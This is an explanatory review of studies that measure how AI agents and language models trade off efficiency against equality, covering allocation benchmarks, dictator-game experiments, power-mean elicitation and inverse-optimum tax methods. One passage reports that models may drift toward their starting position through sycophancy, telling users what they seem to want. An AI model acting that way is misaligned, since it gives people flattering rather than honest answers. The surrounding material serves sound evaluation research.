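Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) studied a similar management decision in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* and reported exchange rates in the original units. They asked 200 people and 21 models to assign projects to either a human worker or an AI system. The manager knew each worker's likely accuracy and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with the alternative. The researchers fitted a logit model to the assignments and divided the coefficient on accuracy by the one on enjoyment, which gives the number of enjoyment points needed to make up for one point of lost accuracy.

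For people the rate was 3.46, meaning that if the human was 10 points less accurate than the AI system, about 35 points of enjoyment made up for it. Thirteen of the 21 models had a significantly different rate, and eight of those required more enjoyment than people did. The manager sees the accuracy and enjoyment of each option before choosing and doesn't have to discover who works well, so skill hardly affects these results.

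In a second experiment, with 600 new participants, the researchers labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes. The number of points of enjoyment people required per point of accuracy lost rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. If the human is 5 points less accurate than the AI system, about 15 points of enjoyment are enough to compensate at low stakes, but it takes about 31 at high stakes. A typical participant would therefore lean towards a human who would gain 20 points of enjoyment when the stakes are low, but towards the AI system when they are high.

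Every model also gave accuracy more weight as the stakes rose, and most shifted much more than people did. The gap between the high-stakes and low-stakes rates was 3.2 for people, while the median gap for models was 18.1. Seventeen models gave more weight to enjoyment than people did at low stakes, and nineteen gave more weight to accuracy than people did at high stakes. A company that tested one of these models on minor projects could conclude that it gave unusual weight to workers' enjoyment, then find that it ignored their enjoyment on an important project.

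At high stakes, 11 models had rates above 20. Twenty is the highest rate the design can measure, because the accuracy figures differed in steps of 5 and enjoyment went no higher than 100 (100 ÷ 5 = 20). Above that, the fitted model picks the more accurate worker in every possible conflict, so the answers can't show whether a model gives accuracy strict priority or just has a very high rate. The researchers also counted reasoning tokens, the text a model writes to itself before answering, for the 10 models that report them. All 10 used more when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted, but nine used fewer at high stakes than at low stakes. That would make sense if a high-stakes label led them to follow a simple rule instead of weighing the two goals.

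One rate per model can hide other patterns too. People gave more weight to a worker's dislike of a task than to enjoyment of it, with rates of 3.01 and 4.05 respectively. Eighteen models also treated the two differently, but six of them gave more weight to enjoyment. To check for similar patterns in the ministry's agent, an evaluator can use small sums in some tasks and large sums in others, and include both pay rises and pay cuts. A litmus score from a task with one level of stakes applies only to that level.

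### The Social Welfare Function benchmark

In the task-assignment study by Shi and colleagues, the model plays the mayor of a small town whose residents are 12 smaller models. The residents range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so some are much more capable than others. In a run of roughly 100 rounds, the mayor assigns them 50 tasks, either mathematics problems or questions that take several steps of research, and may reassign a task if the first resident fails. Residents earn a commission for each assignment whether or not they succeed, so assignments are the benefit the mayor distributes.

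The researchers grouped tasks that the same residents tended to solve, which gave them 63 task flows with a fairly stable order of ability. This stable order puts the two goals in conflict, because concentrating work on the best residents raises both output and inequality. The mayor's instructions are to allocate work "fairly and efficiently". After each round, the mayor sees every resident's record, the Gini coefficient of assignments and the overall return on investment. Return is the number of tasks solved divided by their cost, which is higher for long answers and slow models.

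The overall score is again fairness (1 minus the Gini coefficient) times return. If a few residents share all the work equally and the others get none, fairness equals the share of residents who work, so three out of twelve gives 0.25. Shi and colleagues compared 20 models against four simple rules. The fairness rule picks whoever has had the fewest tasks and breaks ties by return. The efficiency rule picks from the few residents with the highest return so far, the top-half rule picks from the best six, and the random rule picks from all residents at random.

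The table lists the four rules and five of the models. The last two columns show how much of the efficiency rule's extra inequality each allocator accepted and how much of its extra return each gained, on a scale where the fairness rule is 0% and the efficiency rule is 100%.

| Allocator | Fairness | Return | Score | Extra inequality | Extra return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 | 0% | 0% |
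| Efficiency rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 | 51% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 | 66% | 36% |
| Random rule | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 | 20% | −6% |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 | 48% | −5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 | 73% | 9% |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 | 77% | 6% |
| Top-half rule | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 | 60% | −6% |

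DeepSeek-V3 scored highest among the models, but the fairness rule and the efficiency rule both beat it. Random assignment beat 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues infer that most models prefer productivity, and they call this a "utilitarian" orientation. They kept this conclusion when they published the study in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

### Does the result show a utilitarian preference?

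A skilled mayor who cared only about output would have achieved a return close to the efficiency rule's 122, but the models' returns ranged from 35 to 69. GPT-5-High produced about three quarters of the extra inequality and 6% of the extra return, which is a poor tradeoff under almost any set of values.

A mayor who combined the two best rules, using the fairness rule in a random 60% of the task flows and the efficiency rule in the other 40%, would get an average fairness of about 0.675 and an average return of about 72. All 20 models did worse on both measures. Both rules rely only on task counts and returns, which the models also get in their feedback. A mayor who dislikes severe inequality in any single town might reject this mixture, but the comparison shows how much the models could have improved on both goals.

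Shi and colleagues describe one likely cause. The mayor starts with each resident's scores on standard tests, and some models kept relying on these profiles after the residents' actual results were available. Grok 4's assignments had a correlation of 0.879 with the profiles and only 0.258 with actual returns. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 were 0.557 and 0.756. A strong test score is a poor guide to cost, so a mayor who trusts the profiles can send most of the work to capable but expensive residents.

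This kind of misjudgment distorts any tradeoff rate that an analyst calculates from the results. Compared with the fairness rule, GPT-5-High added 54 Gini points of inequality and gained 5.4 points of return. If it foresaw that outcome, it valued a Gini point at no more than 0.1 points of return. If it instead expected the full 83 points that the efficiency rule gained, its choice shows only that it valued a Gini point at no more than 1.5 points of return. An analyst who uses actual returns will make an agent with mistaken beliefs look much less concerned about equality than its choices imply.

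The models may also have been pursuing a goal that the benchmark doesn't count, such as solving as many tasks as possible regardless of cost. A mayor with that goal would favour the strongest residents and end up with high inequality and a modest return. The word "efficiently" in the instructions doesn't clearly rule out this goal, although the feedback includes the return every round. Success rates for each model would show whether it was making this tradeoff.

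Lack of skill can't fully explain the models' results. Equal assignment is easy, because the mayor can see how many tasks each resident has had and only needs to pick whoever has had the fewest. Yet all 20 models spread the work less evenly than random assignment would have. They evidently favoured some residents on purpose, most likely because they expected better results from them. The benchmark therefore supports a weaker claim than its designers make. Models given both goals sacrifice some equality for expected output, but their results don't show at what rate.

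Shi and colleagues also treat one score as evidence of both skill and preference. GPT-5-High came last here despite being near the top of a popular ranking of chat models, and they infer that general ability is a poor guide to allocation skill. They then interpret the high inequality as a preference. Both explanations may be partly true, but a low score can't establish either without a separate measure of the other.

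### The tradeoff inside the benchmark's formula

The benchmark's formula contains its own tradeoff rate, as packages A and B showed earlier, so even a perfectly skilled mayor could lose marks for weighing the two goals differently. When an agent maximises fairness times return, a one-point rise in the Gini is acceptable if return rises by more than return divided by fairness, with fairness in points. This threshold is 0.4 points of return at the fairness rule's position (38.90 ÷ 95.9), 0.9 at DeepSeek-V3's and 4.9 at the efficiency rule's, so the formula makes equality far more valuable where there is little of it.

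Using the square root of fairness in the score would penalize unfairness less and change the order. Based on the averages in the table, the efficiency rule would score about 61 and the fairness rule about 38, reversing their places. Claude Sonnet 4 would score 48 and overtake DeepSeek-V3 at 42. Shi and colleagues chose the plain product so that an allocator couldn't score well while completely neglecting one goal. That aim is reasonable, but many other formulas would also serve it. The shares in the last two columns of the table don't depend on this choice.

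### Output limits and persuasion

Shi and colleagues also tested whether models become more utilitarian when they explain less, by telling nine models to limit their reasoning to one short sentence. Inequality rose in eight of them, as the researchers expected, but return rose in only five. In the other four, both fairness and return fell. Hunyuan-TurboS's Gini coefficient, for example, rose from 0.554 to 0.738 while its return fell from 69 to 47. A model that gets worse on both goals has become less competent at the task, and its priorities may not have changed.

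Some of the changes in return under the output limits didn't come from shorter reasoning. o3's output averaged 364 tokens without the limit and 365 with it, yet its return fell from 52 to 41. GPT-5-High wrote more under a milder request for brevity than it had without one, and its return rose from 44 to 55. Either the new wording affected the models in some other way or results vary considerably between runs. Repeating the original condition several times would show how large a change must be to exceed the normal variation between runs. The abstract of the July 2026 version no longer mentions output limits.

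The persuasion experiment tested ten models with four additions to the instructions. One, a threat, ordered the mayor to be fair for the sake of every resident's welfare, or face possible dismissal. Another, a temptation, gave the same order and added that fairness could strengthen the mayor's position. These two each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, while return fell by 6.3 points under the threat and 7.3 under the temptation. Two softer messages, which described fairness as a principle of justice or as part of the team's culture, raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

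Shi and colleagues conclude that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But of the four prompts, only the two effective ones also ordered the model to be fair, so the models may have followed the order and ignored the threatened consequences. A fifth prompt containing only the order would help test this.

For inferring priorities, the experiment is more useful as evidence of what the models could have done. Claude Sonnet 4 raised its fairness by 0.23 under the threat and lost 18 points of return, so it could have spread the work more evenly before. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly on both measures under the same prompt, as did DeepSeek-V3 under the temptation. At least on average, those two had been giving up equality without gaining anything in exchange.

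### Separating what an agent wants from what it can do

Researchers who design AI tests distinguish capability from propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it "tends to do". Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that many tests mix the two up, because the test situations vary in difficulty as well as in what they tempt the model to do.

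Their remedy is to make the tasks so easy that ability hardly matters. Each question has three options. Two suit agents with opposite biases, and the third is irrelevant or plainly worse, so an agent that often picks it is answering carelessly. In one example, an agent must take the pot with more money but may prefer red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Widening the gap step by step measures the bias in dollars, much as the ministry's packages measure equality in points of growth.

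The statistical model behind their tests differs from the usual one for ability. Tests of ability assume that more is always better. With a propensity, success often requires being neither too high nor too low, so the researchers multiply two logistic curves:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)),

where θ is the agent's propensity, *l* and *u* are the limits of the acceptable band, *a* sets how sharply success falls off outside it, *A* scales the peak to 1, and σ is the logistic function. Consider a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. On a scale of risk aversion from −3 to 3, the researchers place the limits for this question at −3 and 1, where the chance of success is about one half.

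This model requires a correct answer, which the ministry hasn't given. It could give one by stating a range of acceptable rates, for example that a Gini point should be worth between 0.1 and 0.3 points of growth. The analyst could then estimate how likely the agent is to stay within that range. Even without a range, the ministry's agent should start with an easy version of the task, where it can see the effects of each assignment or policy, as the managers in the study by Collins and colleagues could. It should then face a version where it has to learn those effects. If its priorities look different in the second version, the cause is probably its beliefs or its skill.

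A bad result doesn't prove a lack of ability either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (its expression on one occasion). A child may fail a test because she misunderstood the question, and a language model may fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on its output. In the mayor task, the model saw only the three most recent turns and the running totals. With a longer memory, some models might have relied less on the initial profiles.

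Single-goal runs are the most direct way to find out what the agent can achieve under the same conditions, and they can also correct the litmus score. For example, the careless agent, with revenue of 75 and inequality of 50, scored 0.70. When told to pursue only revenue, it might reach 80, with inequality of 60. When told to pursue only equality, it might get inequality no lower than 48, with revenue of 74. On a scale from its equality-only result (0) to its revenue-only result (1), its original result would score (1 × 6 + 2 × 12) ÷ (6² + 12²), or 0.17. The agent seemed to put revenue first, but it was doing nearly as much for equality as it could.

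## Measuring aversion to inequality

An agent that gives up growth for a lower Gini coefficient may want to help the poorest people or to close the gaps between people. Or it may care only about total welfare and believe that money does more good for the poor. These priorities can favour different policies. Hosseini and Khanna give an example in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, where an agent divides three goods between two people who value them differently, and may leave some goods unused. The division with the largest total gives payoffs of 80 and 40. Payoffs of 45 and 65 are best for whoever gets less. Payoffs of 35 and 35 remove the gap but leave both people worse off than payoffs of 45 and 65.

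The Gini falls from 0.17 to 0.09 to 0 across these three divisions, so an analyst can't tell from a preference for lower Ginis whether an agent wants to help the worst off or would close gaps even if that left everyone worse off. To find out, the analyst has to show the agent what each person or group would get.

### From the total to the worst off

A single formula, the power mean, covers the priorities from caring only about the total to caring only about the worst off. For incomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it is

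M = [(*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) ÷ *n*]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, the power mean of incomes is the ordinary average, which ranks societies of the same size by total income. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest income. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson described the same range with a parameter ε = 1 − *p*, which rises from 0 for someone who counts only total income to infinity for someone who counts only the worst off. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) cites a proof that, under a few technical assumptions, every welfare function that meets the standard conditions of social choice theory is a power mean.

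Suppose the ministry's agent must choose between two policies. One leaves two households with incomes of 20 and 80, and the other leaves them with 40 and 45. The last column of the table shows the most the agent would take from a household with 80 to give one more unit to a household with 20. For small transfers, this amount is 4 to the power of ε.

| *p* | ε | Mean of (20, 80) | Mean of (40, 45) | Preferred | Taken per unit given |
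|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 42.5 | (20, 80) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 45 | 42.5 | (20, 80) | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 42.4 | (40, 45) | 4 |
| −1 | 2 | 32 | 42.4 | (40, 45) | 16 |
| −∞ | ∞ | 20 | 40 | (40, 45) | no limit |

The preference switches near *p* = 0.25, or an ε of about 0.75. An agent that chooses (40, 45) therefore has an ε above 0.75, and one that chooses (20, 80) has an ε below it. A second choice can give the other bound. Between (80, 40) and (45, 65), the preference switches at an ε of about 2.1, so an agent that chose (40, 45) and then (80, 40) would have an ε between 0.75 and 2.1.

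Each mean in the table is Atkinson's "equally distributed equivalent". *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) explains this as the income that would produce the same welfare as the actual distribution if everyone received it. For an agent with an ε of 1, incomes of 20 and 80 are worth the same as 40 each, so it would give up a fifth of total income to make the two households equal. Atkinson's index of inequality is this share, 0.20. The analyst has to state ε before calculating the index, so the value judgement is explicit, unlike in the Gini.

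Some agents don't fit any power mean. Under the formula, a gain to one person is never bad when nobody else loses, so no value of *p* ranks (35, 35) above (45, 65). To test for a dislike of gaps themselves, the analyst can offer to raise the richer household's income from 45 to 60 while the other stays at 40. An agent that maximizes the total accepts, one that maximizes only the lowest income is indifferent, and one that dislikes gaps may refuse.

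Multiplying every income by ten doesn't change how a power mean ranks two distributions, so it ranks (200, 800) against (400, 450) the same way as (20, 80) against (40, 45). *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) develops a theory in which aversion to inequality can change with the level of welfare. An analyst can test whether a model's aversion changes in this way by repeating the questions with every income multiplied by ten.

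### Comparing the parameter with people's

A high ε for income doesn't necessarily mean that an agent values equality. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, an agent that cares only about total welfare will behave as if its ε were 1. To separate aversion to inequality from the diminishing value of income, the analyst can describe people's wellbeing instead of their incomes. Layard and Oparina (2026) did this with 2,068 British adults in *What is the public's social welfare function?* They assigned a value of 100 to raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 out of 10, then asked respondents to value the higher steps. The median value of going from 9 to 10 was 49, and the median answers fit an ε of 0.48.

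Estimates for people depend heavily on the question. Layard and Oparina report that studies of income usually find an ε between 0.1 and 0.5 when participants decide whether to take money from a richer person and give some of it to a poorer one. The estimates run from 1 to over 3 when participants choose between whole societies. (20, 80) ranks above (40, 45) for values of ε in the first range and below it for values in the second, so an analyst could call the same model unusually egalitarian or unusually indifferent to inequality, depending on which range they used. The ministry's agent chooses between whole distributions, so the second range is the fairer comparison.

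Confusion also lowers the estimate. In the British survey, people who said the question made no sense to them had an ε of −0.10, compared with 0.61 for those who said it made complete sense. A model that misreads the numbers could likewise look indifferent to inequality.

People also differ widely around the average. *Labor Market Returns to Education and Intra-family Educational Inequality* (2026) estimated the parameter for 246 parents who divided payoffs between children. About 12.6% of them followed the worst-off rule, 10.6% maximised the total, and the rest fell in between. When several divisions gave the same total, the parents who maximised the total often chose the most equal one. A model at either extreme would resemble a minority of these parents.

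Measuring attitudes to risk is not a good substitute for testing inequality aversion directly, although economists use the same formula for both. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 73% of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. The ministry therefore can't infer how its agent would treat poor households from the risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster measured in investment choices.

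### A search that depends on where it starts

An analyst can estimate the parameter with few questions by choosing each question based on the previous answer. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) used this method on GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*. They described situations such as disaster relief, where each option imposes losses on several groups, and had each model choose between two options at a time.

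For losses, aversion to inequality means a *p* above 1 rather than below it. At *p* = 1 only the sum of the losses counts. As *p* grows, the largest loss counts for more, and at infinity only the largest loss counts. Suppose option X causes losses of 10 and 50, and option Y causes two losses of 35. X has the smaller total and Y the smaller maximum, and the preference switches from X to Y near *p* = 1.8. A model that picks Y must have a *p* above about 1.8, so the next pair should have a switching point higher than that. If every answer halves the remaining range, ten answers narrow it about a thousandfold.

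The search took ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25. Becquey and colleagues ran it 100 times from each of two starting points, with the models' temperature set to zero. When the search for the disaster scenario began at *p* = 1, all four models appeared approximately utilitarian, meaning they minimised total losses. When it began at infinity, they tended to appear more egalitarian.

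If a model had one fixed *p* and always answered accordingly, both searches would end at the same value, so their disagreement is evidence against the claim that the search had found a stable value. The researchers set a small margin of error, 0.0001, measured as the largest possible difference between the scores from the estimated formula and the true one, but this margin assumes that every answer was correct. The search also permanently discards the part of the range that each answer rules out. If a model with a *p* of 3 mistakenly chooses X in the example above, all later questions concern values below 1.8, and even perfect answers to them can't bring the estimate back to 3.

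Becquey and colleagues suggest that the early dilemmas keep models close to their starting position, possibly through sycophancy, the tendency to say what a user seems to want to hear. They propose mixing in random dilemmas so that the sequence no longer points the model towards one answer, but they haven't tested this. An analyst can also ask each question in a fresh session. If the two starting points still give different results, earlier questions can't be the cause.

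A slower but safer approach is to choose all the pairs at random in advance and fit *p* to the full set of answers, so that no single mistake decides the result. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reasonable number of pairwise comparisons is enough to learn a power mean even when some answers are noisy. Systematic bias would remain a problem, so the analyst should still run the adaptive search from both ends and report both values if they differ.

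The search may still be useful for comparing models. In the disaster scenario, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 were more utilitarian than Llama 4. If all the models start from the same point, and that point affects their estimates to a similar degree, such a difference can be informative even when the level of each estimate isn't.

### Being ahead and being behind

Power means suit an agent that distributes benefits among other people. An agent that negotiates for a client or divides money between itself and someone else has a stake in the outcome, and may mind being behind more than being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a formula for this case. For someone who gets *x* while one other person gets *y*, it is

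*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The parameter α measures dislike of being behind, and β measures dislike of being ahead. If an agent that is ahead gives the other person a dollar, it loses that dollar but narrows the gap by two, so it gains only if β is above 0.5. With a β above 1, it would destroy a dollar of its own just to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible. When the agent is behind, an α of 4 means it would pay a dollar to cut the other person's payoff by 1.25 dollars. Neither of these last two choices can raise a power mean, because the first makes the agent worse off without helping anyone and the second makes both people worse off.

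The formula doesn't cover inequality between other people, so it can't describe how the ministry's agent weighs one household against another. But many studies of language models use it because they rely on the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Under the formula, a divider with a β below 0.5 keeps everything, and one with a β above 0.5 splits the money equally. An equal split therefore shows only that β is at least 0.5, or that the agent follows a rule such as "always share equally".

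Changing how much the other player receives for each dollar the agent gives up narrows the possible range of β. If the other player receives 25 cents, the gap between them shrinks by 1.25 dollars, and giving is worthwhile only if β is above 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. If the other player receives three dollars, a β above 0.25 is enough. An agent that splits the money in the ordinary game but keeps it in the 25-cent version would have a β between 0.5 and 0.8.

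### What a Federal Reserve study found

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a staff working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight models a version of the dictator game. One player divided a pot and the other could refuse the offer, but the divider would then keep the whole pot, so a selfish divider should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half. Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

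The researchers fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula and concluded that most of the models were more averse to inequality than people are. They swap the formula's two letters, so their α is Fehr and Schmidt's β. In the original notation, β was above 1 for eight of the nine models they could fit. Taken literally, these values mean that the eight models would throw money away to reduce their lead, although the game never offered them that choice.

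The offers don't determine the size of β, because the fitted formula also contains a noise parameter λ, and the predicted offers depend only on (2β − 1) ÷ λ and (2α + 1) ÷ λ. For example, α = 1.5, β = 1.5 and λ = 0.3 predict the same offers as α = 0.5, β = 1 and λ = 0.15. The offers do show whether β is above 0.5, and for most of these models it was. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, put the average β for people at 0.331, based on 289 estimates of the formula's parameters. The data therefore indicate that most of the models dislike being ahead more than the average person does, but not how much more.

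The models' explanations also raise doubts about what the offers measure. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. That would be a good reason if a refusal cost the divider money, but in this game it doesn't. A model that confuses this game with a better-known one may be offering more to avoid a refusal, and its offers would then be weak evidence of how much it dislikes inequality.

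The model's offers varied widely with its assigned role. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% of the pot when playing "Player A", 16% when the prompt addressed it directly as the divider, and 1% when it advised Player A. Cook and colleagues treat this as an effect of perspective. But the advice prompt also reminded the model that Player A wanted as many points as possible, which amounts to an instruction to be selfish. The study would need an advice prompt without that reminder to show how much the role itself matters.

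The researchers then masked the game by giving it a different economic setting with the same payoffs. In one version, a currency trader could offer a discount to an institutional buyer, and would sell at the full market price if the buyer refused. Offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero. Phi 4's offer fell from about half of the pot to 16% or less in versions about a landlord's rent cut, but stayed at about half in a version about selling leftover yen to a friend or acquaintance. None of the models tested made significantly different offers to a best friend than to an acquaintance.

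Cook and colleagues suggest that masking works partly because it makes models rely less on research they have learned about these games, which would mean the original offers partly reflect a remembered answer. But the masked versions also remove good reasons to share. Two players dividing a common pot start as equals, whereas a trader already owns the currency and has no obvious reason to give money to a financial institution. An agent with a steady dislike of inequality could reasonably share in the first case and not in the second. Under either explanation, a β from the dictator game doesn't predict how the same model would behave in a market.

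The researchers also shifted the models' offers by changing their internal activity. They measured how a model's activity differed between prompts that called it "rationally optimizing" and prompts that called it "fair and equitable", then added that difference to its activity while it played. This moved offers towards zero or towards half, and at extreme strengths even Gemma 3 began to share. Telling the models to imitate fictional people had much less influence. The choice among 60 such people explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other models.

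### Equal splits and sudden jumps

Other studies confirm that models tend to split money equally, but also show that some models readily change their offers when the wording changes. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the dictator game. The typical answer was a 50–50 split, while people give away about 28% on average. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to the equal split. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". A dislike of inequality can't explain that difference, because the two words mean the same thing.

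The choice of game can change which kind of inequality a model seems to dislike more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found the reverse for a Gemma model, with an α of 0.454 and a β of 0.542, in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing. A player with that β would split equally in the dictator game, but Gemma 3 kept everything when Cook and colleagues tested it.

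A formula with a constant rate can also misdescribe how models react to unfairness. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and four models could pay to punish someone for an unfair division. People punished more often as the division became more unequal. The models' punishment jumped as soon as a 15–15 split became 16–14, then stayed about the same up to 20–10. The models were also less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. A rule such as "punish any unequal split" describes this pattern better than an α or a β does. To detect such a rule, an analyst needs to test very small gaps as well as large ones.

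### Proposing a fair division and recognising one

A model may prefer equality but fail to find an equal outcome. To separate preference from ability, Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro both to propose divisions and to choose from a list. They used ten problems from an earlier study of people, and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. Because they asked for the fairest division, the answers show which idea of fairness a model applies, but not how much output it would give up for fairness.

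In one problem, exactly one division gave everyone the same payoff. People proposed it in 32.6% of their answers, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. In another problem, respondents could use a small sum of money to even out the payoffs. People found the equal solution 55.1% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-4o, 2% for Gemini and 0% for the other two. These results suggest that the models tolerate much more inequality than people do.

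When Hosseini and Khanna gave the models four or five divisions to choose from, GPT-4o and Claude chose the equal one more than 80% of the time in the problem where they had almost never proposed it. Both made similar choices when the other options were much more unequal. Gemini and Llama still chose equal divisions in less than 2% of their answers, and Gemini most often chose the division with the largest total.

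The low figures for GPT-4o and Claude in the first task therefore seem to reflect how they built their answers. The models' explanations show that they gave each good to whoever valued it most, a method that rarely produces equal payoffs, and that they often compared values incorrectly. Even when told to care about minimising inequality, GPT-4o found an equal division only about 17% of the time, and the other models did worse. A real preference for other goals is more plausible for Gemini and Llama, because they passed over equal divisions that they only had to recognise.

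The ministry's agent could likewise pick the more equal package from a list but write unequal policies when it designs them itself, because it then has to work out who gains and loses from each measure. An analyst should therefore give it the same problem in both forms, and include a version of the design task in which equality is the only goal.

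## Reading priorities from budgets and simulated governments

Each of the ministry's packages comes with its results, but a real ministry chooses policies, such as a tax rate or a training scheme, and has to guess their effects. An agent in that position makes choices that reflect its beliefs about those effects as well as its values.

Suppose the agent divides 12 billion between a growth programme and an equality programme. It gives the two goals equal weight, and its utility from each is the square root of the result. If it believes that both programmes are equally effective, it spends 6 billion on each. If it believes that the growth programme achieves twice as much per billion, it maximises

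√(2*g*) + √(12 − *g*),

where *g* is the amount spent on growth. The best split is 8 billion for growth and 4 billion for equality, or 67% and 33%. An analyst who assumed equal effectiveness would read this as a difference in values. Under that assumption, spending is proportional to the square of each goal's weight, so a two-to-one split implies that growth has √2, or 1.41, times the weight of equality.

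The same belief can push spending the other way. If utility rises with the logarithm of results, the agent splits the money equally whatever it believes about effectiveness. If it cares more about whichever goal is lagging, with a utility of −1 ÷ result, it gives the more effective programme only 41% of the money, because that programme needs less to do well. An analyst therefore can't correct for beliefs without also knowing how quickly the agent's gains in utility shrink as results improve.

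Choices about liberty and stability have the same ambiguity. Suppose an emergency law would let the police ban protests, at a cost of 5 liberty points. As in the earlier discrete-choice example, the agent values a liberty point at 0.05 units of utility and a one-percentage-point cut in the risk of unrest at 0.3. If it expects the law to cut the risk from 10% to 4%, it gains 1.8 − 0.25 = 1.55 and adopts the law. If it expects the bans to anger people and raise the risk to 11%, it loses 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and refuses. The agent's weights are the same in both cases, but an observer who saw only the refusal could mistake it for a strong commitment to liberty.

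### What tax rates reveal about a government

Economists have the same difficulty with real governments, which rarely say how much a poor household counts relative to a rich one. Economists who use the inverse-optimum method assume that the taxes a government has chosen maximise some welfare function, then work backwards to the weights that would make those taxes the best choice.

Bourguignon and Spadaro (2008), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, explain the method with a thought experiment. A government slightly raises the tax bill of everyone who earns more than a certain amount. High earners pay more, but people near the threshold now keep less of any extra earnings, so they work less and pay less tax. The government shares whatever extra revenue remains equally among the whole population. If the existing taxes were already the best available, this change can't raise or lower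 welfare. The weight on a euro for people above the threshold, relative to a euro given to everyone, must then equal the share of each extra euro of tax that the government actually gains:

*S* = 1 − [*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)] × [ε ÷ (1 + ε)] × *a*

Here *t* is the tax rate on an extra euro of earnings at the threshold. The elasticity ε measures how strongly people's work responds to take-home pay, so ε = 0.5 means that 10% more pay per hour leads to about 5% more work. The parameter *a* describes how quickly the number of people falls as earning power rises.

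With a top tax rate of 55%, an *a* of 3 and an ε of 0.1, the government gains 67 cents from each extra euro of tax, so keeping the rate at 55% implies a weight of 0.67 on the rich. If ε is 0.5 instead, it loses 22 cents, and the implied weight is −0.22. A government that believed ε was 0.5 and still kept the rate at 55% would be giving up revenue to make rich people poorer.

Bourguignon and Spadaro found this reversal in French data. They applied the method to single workers in a 1995 household survey and counted health insurance contributions as taxes. Every income group had a positive weight at an elasticity of 0.1, but the richest 5% had negative weights at 0.5. The sign changed at an elasticity of about 0.35, or about 0.75 when they left out the health contributions. They conclude that the French authorities either believed high earners would respond little to taxes or placed a negative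 value on their income. We can't tell which from tax rates alone. Bourguignon and Spadaro also prove that, under mild conditions, any tax system is consistent with non-negative weights if the government believes the elasticity is low enough.

Weights for the United States depend less on this assumption. *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimated them from all American income tax returns for 2012. They fell from about 1.15 for the poorest to 0.65 for the richest, a ratio of 1.77. If taxes didn't change behaviour, every weight would be 1. The main estimates use an elasticity of 0.3 for most taxpayers, but the poor also had higher weights than the rich at 0.1 and 0.5. The gap widened as the elasticity rose, so the ordering is more reliable than the ratio.

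Hendren reads the weights as costs, so he doesn't need to assume that the government chose its taxes well. A weight of 1.15 then means that giving a low earner a dollar costs the government $1.15, partly because some people adjust their earnings to qualify for a larger tax credit. The same figure can therefore describe either a government's values or what it costs the government to give people money.

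One improvement is to estimate people's responses instead of assuming them. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* does this for 17 EU countries and the United States, using the same data to estimate the responses and the weights. The weights mostly pass basic consistency checks, except those for the working poor in some countries. But the government's choice depended on how it expected people to respond, which may differ from the measured elasticity. An analyst studying an AI agent has an advantage because they can ask the agent for its forecasts or tell it what the effects will be.

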